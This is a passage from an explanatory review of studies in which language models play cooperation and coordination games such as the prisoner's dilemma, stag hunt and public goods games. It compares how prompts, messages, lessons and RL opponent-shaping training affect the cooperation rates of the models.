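It is harder to explain why a model would cooperate less in the stag hunt, where cooperating can earn a higher reward than defecting. Concern for the partner may be part of the answer. An agent that values both rewards equally loses nothing by cooperating with a defector in the running example's prisoner's dilemma, but in the T = 4 stag hunt it needs to be at least 25% confident that its partner will cooperate. Claude 4.5 Opus could be cautious for this reason, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two games' stories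 differ in subject as well as in payoffs. GPT-5.1 also chose each story's payoffs separately, so the threshold could vary from one stag hunt to the next.

### Adding numbers and removing stories

Cobben and colleagues then added the payoffs to the stories. Across 14 models, equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, while choices that maximised the players' total payoff fell by 10.6. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The ranking of the payoffs stayed the same throughout, so most of the cooperation in the original test depended on the wording.

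The researchers also told six models about arrangements that might help, such as side payments, penalties for breaking an agreement, or a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. Averaged over the benchmark's six games, every arrangement increased the share of choices that were best for the group. The gains ranged from 3 points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. Payments and penalties slightly reduced equilibrium play by the researchers' measure. But a large enough payment or penalty makes cooperation an equilibrium, so these models may have been responding correctly to the new incentives. The mediator had the largest effect without changing any payoffs, which suggests that models often follow recommendations.

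The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) stated the payoffs in plain sentences, without a story, and labelled the actions with arbitrary letters that changed between trials. The experiment covered 25 models and 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew how many rounds there would be. In a set of ten cooperation games, four of them prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

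That range is partly due to the models facing different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played other language models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more against more cooperative opponents.

Some models behaved very differently in the two studies. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 49% of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories. GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 66% of the stories but only 6.3% of the time in Affonso's games, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18% of the stories and 57% of the time in the games. Affonso's games also differed from the stories in being repeated, which gives players a reason to cooperate in early rounds. A model's cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt and the number of rounds.

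Affonso's battery also included two stag hunts. Hunting stag is the better choice when the chance that the partner hunts stag is above 2/3 in the standard version and 3/4 in the riskier one, so a player who expects 70% of partners to hunt stag should hunt stag in the first and hare in the second. The study's coordination score can't show whether models did this, because two players who both hunt hare have also coordinated, and because the score combines both stag hunts with four other games, including matching pennies, where one player wins by failing to match. Scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.62 to 0.85, and Affonso concludes that models converge on coordination. Similar scores needn't mean that models play the stag hunt similarly, and cooperation in that game ranged from 20% to 85% in Cobben and colleagues' stories.

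Results for one generation of models also don't reliably predict results for the next. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash among Google's. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in both studies, and two of Cobben and colleagues' 15 models were no longer available from their providers before the researchers could repeat the test.

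### Adjusting to earlier moves

Within a game, many models respond strongly to their opponent's moves. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to tit for tat. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% and 0.3% of the time, respectively, which looks more like a trigger strategy. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), so an opponent could gain by defecting against it.

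The last round helps separate models that cooperate for future payoffs from those that cooperate for another reason. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so greed in a prisoner's dilemma returns to its one-round value. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as if it were following the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not apply this reasoning about the last round. In a stag hunt, the last round gives no new reason to defect, because a player who expects the partner to hunt stag still does best by hunting stag too.

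In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied adjustment in stag hunts played by groups of two to five copies of the same model. The hunt succeeded if at least a set number of players hunted stag. Stag hunters each earned 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare hunters always earned 2. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile if the hunt is at least 50% likely to succeed. In a group of five where three must hunt stag, each of the other players must do so with a probability of about 0.39 to reach 50%. If all five must hunt stag, the required probability rises to 0.84.

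Players moved in turn and saw the moves before theirs. A program secretly reversed some players' moves, which changed both what the others saw and the result of the hunt. Liu and colleagues used the visible moves to estimate how likely others were to hunt stag, then compared the estimate with the threshold. The players' own choices matched this rule on 83% to 85% of turns, depending on the estimation method. An agent that always hunts stag would also match the rule whenever most visible moves were stag, so the match rate alone isn't strong evidence that players followed it. Six of the seven models also generally hunted stag more often as the estimate rose above the threshold, which is stronger evidence. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model with a stated size.

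The prompt included the game's name and the instruction to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium", which favours stag whatever the payoffs. This may be why the players' own choices were hard to disrupt. In groups of five that needed three hunters, the hunt succeeded 12% of the time when the program reversed four players' moves. Without that round's reversals, the players' choices would have produced success 78% of the time, so most of the failures came from the program rather than from players losing confidence in each other.

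### Hunts that need everyone

A hunt that fails if even one player leaves requires much more trust than a hunt for two. Suppose there are n players, a successful hunt pays R, a failed one pays 0 and hare always pays h. If each of the others hunts stag independently with probability q, the hunt succeeds with probability qⁿ⁻¹ when the player joins. Joining pays at least as much as hare if

q ≥ (h/R)^(1/(n − 1))

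The table applies this formula to the payoffs from two experiments. The first used four players and the second used ten.

| Payoffs | Two players | Four players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for success, 3 for hare | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 20 for success, 12 for hare | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

These thresholds may overstate the difficulty of coordinating when all the players are copies of one model. Copies given the same prompt tend to make the same choice, so if one hunts stag, the others are more likely to as well.

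Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran a four-player stag hunt with Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. When all four players were different models and couldn't communicate, none ever hunted stag. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from the same model family, 52.2% of choices were stag. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that related models share habits that help them coordinate. But the prompt didn't tell players which models they were playing with, so the difference may come from which models took part.

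In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran the ten-player stag hunt for 20 rounds with copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. They measured the group's total payoff, giving slightly less weight to later rounds. On this measure, hunting stag successfully in every round would score about 2,566, and hunting hare in every round about 1,540. Groups averaged 2,082 even when players couldn't see any other individual's moves. They must have hunted stag successfully in many rounds, although stag was the better choice only for a player who was at least about 94% sure that each of the others would hunt it too.

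The game that required more trust produced more cooperation. The prompts might explain this, since the payoffs can't. Madmoun and Lahlou told players that their "sole objective" was to maximise their personal score, and described hare as the low-risk outcome. Ilami and Heydari told players that everyone would earn "far more" by coordinating on stag. The experiments also used different models, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

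### Seeing what others did

Ilami and Heydari mainly asked whether players do better when they can see more of each other's past moves. They varied the number of observation links from 0 to 90, at which point everyone could see everyone else. In the stag hunt, more links had no significant effect on the group's payoff. In a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool, the group's score fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all 90. Players who saw low contributions tended to contribute less.

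This is the reverse of what one would expect from the payoffs of a single round. Players got back only half a token for each token they contributed to the pool, so keeping it was dominant and the other players' choices shouldn't have mattered. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends entirely on what the others do.

The design explains much of the result. Even without links, players in the stag hunt learned after every round whether the hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen hare. Knowing which players had chosen hare added little, because one was enough to ruin the hunt. Groups were also doing well already, so they had little room to improve. Ilami and Heydari required all ten players to hunt because the model coordinated too easily under any lower requirement. Their result therefore doesn't show that information is unimportant in stag hunts generally, especially where players start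 without any report of what the group did.

### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a version in which each player sent the group one word before choosing. The word was cheap talk, meaning that sending it didn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to a choice. Stag choices rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups with two pairs. The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

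The payoffs make these messages fairly easy to believe, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and has no reason to lie. But the message condition also changed the instructions. Players read that their word should help them coordinate with the others, and the next prompt included a question about whether the words they had received signalled an intention to cooperate. Some of the improvement may come from these hints, and giving players the same instructions without delivering their messages would show how much. The players also had only three rounds, although the prompt for the version without messages specified ten, so the results are weak evidence of whether a group could recover from early failures.

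Messages were less useful when players had a reason to break their promises. In a public goods game with punishment, each token contributed returned 0.4 to its owner. Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers raised the return to exactly 1, players lost nothing by contributing, and communication raised contributions from 55% to 100%. They describe this version as having higher stakes, though it made cooperation easier. They also used it to test newer models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, so that test doesn't show that those models would behave the same way in a stag hunt.

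Messages can do harm in chicken, because the best reply to someone who promises to swerve is to drive straight. Cobben and colleagues found that adding messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%.

### Carrying lessons from one game to another

A model can also learn from advice about earlier games in its prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou had groups play short prisoner's dilemmas and a public goods game before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson based on it, and the researchers added the lesson to the players' next prompt. One lesson recommended defecting starting in the first round.

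Groups that received these lessons earned an average of 153.6 in the final game, compared with 211.7 for groups that hadn't played the earlier games. Groups that played the same sequence but received only neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. The lower earnings were therefore caused by the written lessons, not the experience of playing. The players applied a conclusion about short games with a dominant action to a longer game in which punishment could support cooperation.

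The people in Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment learned a more useful lesson from playing stag hunts and chose higher numbers in a new game afterward. Madmoun and Lahlou note that starting language models on coordination games might also lead to better results, but they didn't test this.

### Training on the payoffs

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, went further and changed the model's weights by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, with PPO on repeated versions of both games. Their prisoner's dilemma had T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Their stag hunt swapped the top two payoffs, giving R = 4 and T = 3, with a threshold of 1/2. Apart from the payoffs, the prompts differed only in the letters that stood for the actions.

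The researchers first paired two ordinary learners, each of which updated its weights after every 20 rounds. They then replaced one with a "shaper", which kept a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated five times. The shaper could therefore learn how its behaviour affected its partner's learning. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
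|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper's R raised to 6 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The same training method led to exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperation in the stag hunt, probably because the payoffs differ. A shaper earns the most in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating, but in the stag hunt it earns the most when both players hunt stag. The exploited partner could have raised its reward from 0.10 to about 1 by always defecting, so this outcome isn't an equilibrium and might not survive further training.

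In the third game, only the shaper's payoffs changed, and its partner still faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium in a single round, but over many rounds the shaper could respond to its partner's choices in ways that made cooperation worth learning.

Without a shaper, nine of the ten pairs in the stag hunt settled on hare. Under the simple policy gradient update described earlier, half of all possible starting points would lead to stag in this game, so the model may have initially favoured hare. The letters used to label the actions could be enough to cause this bias. In the prisoner's dilemma, the untrained model's probability of cooperating in the first round was 0.12 when the letters for cooperating and defecting were I and X, and 0.68 when they were N and Y. The shaper exploited its partner with either set of letters. In a stag hunt with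 a threshold of 1/2, the same change of letters could put two ordinary learners on opposite sides of the boundary. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested different letters only in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies.
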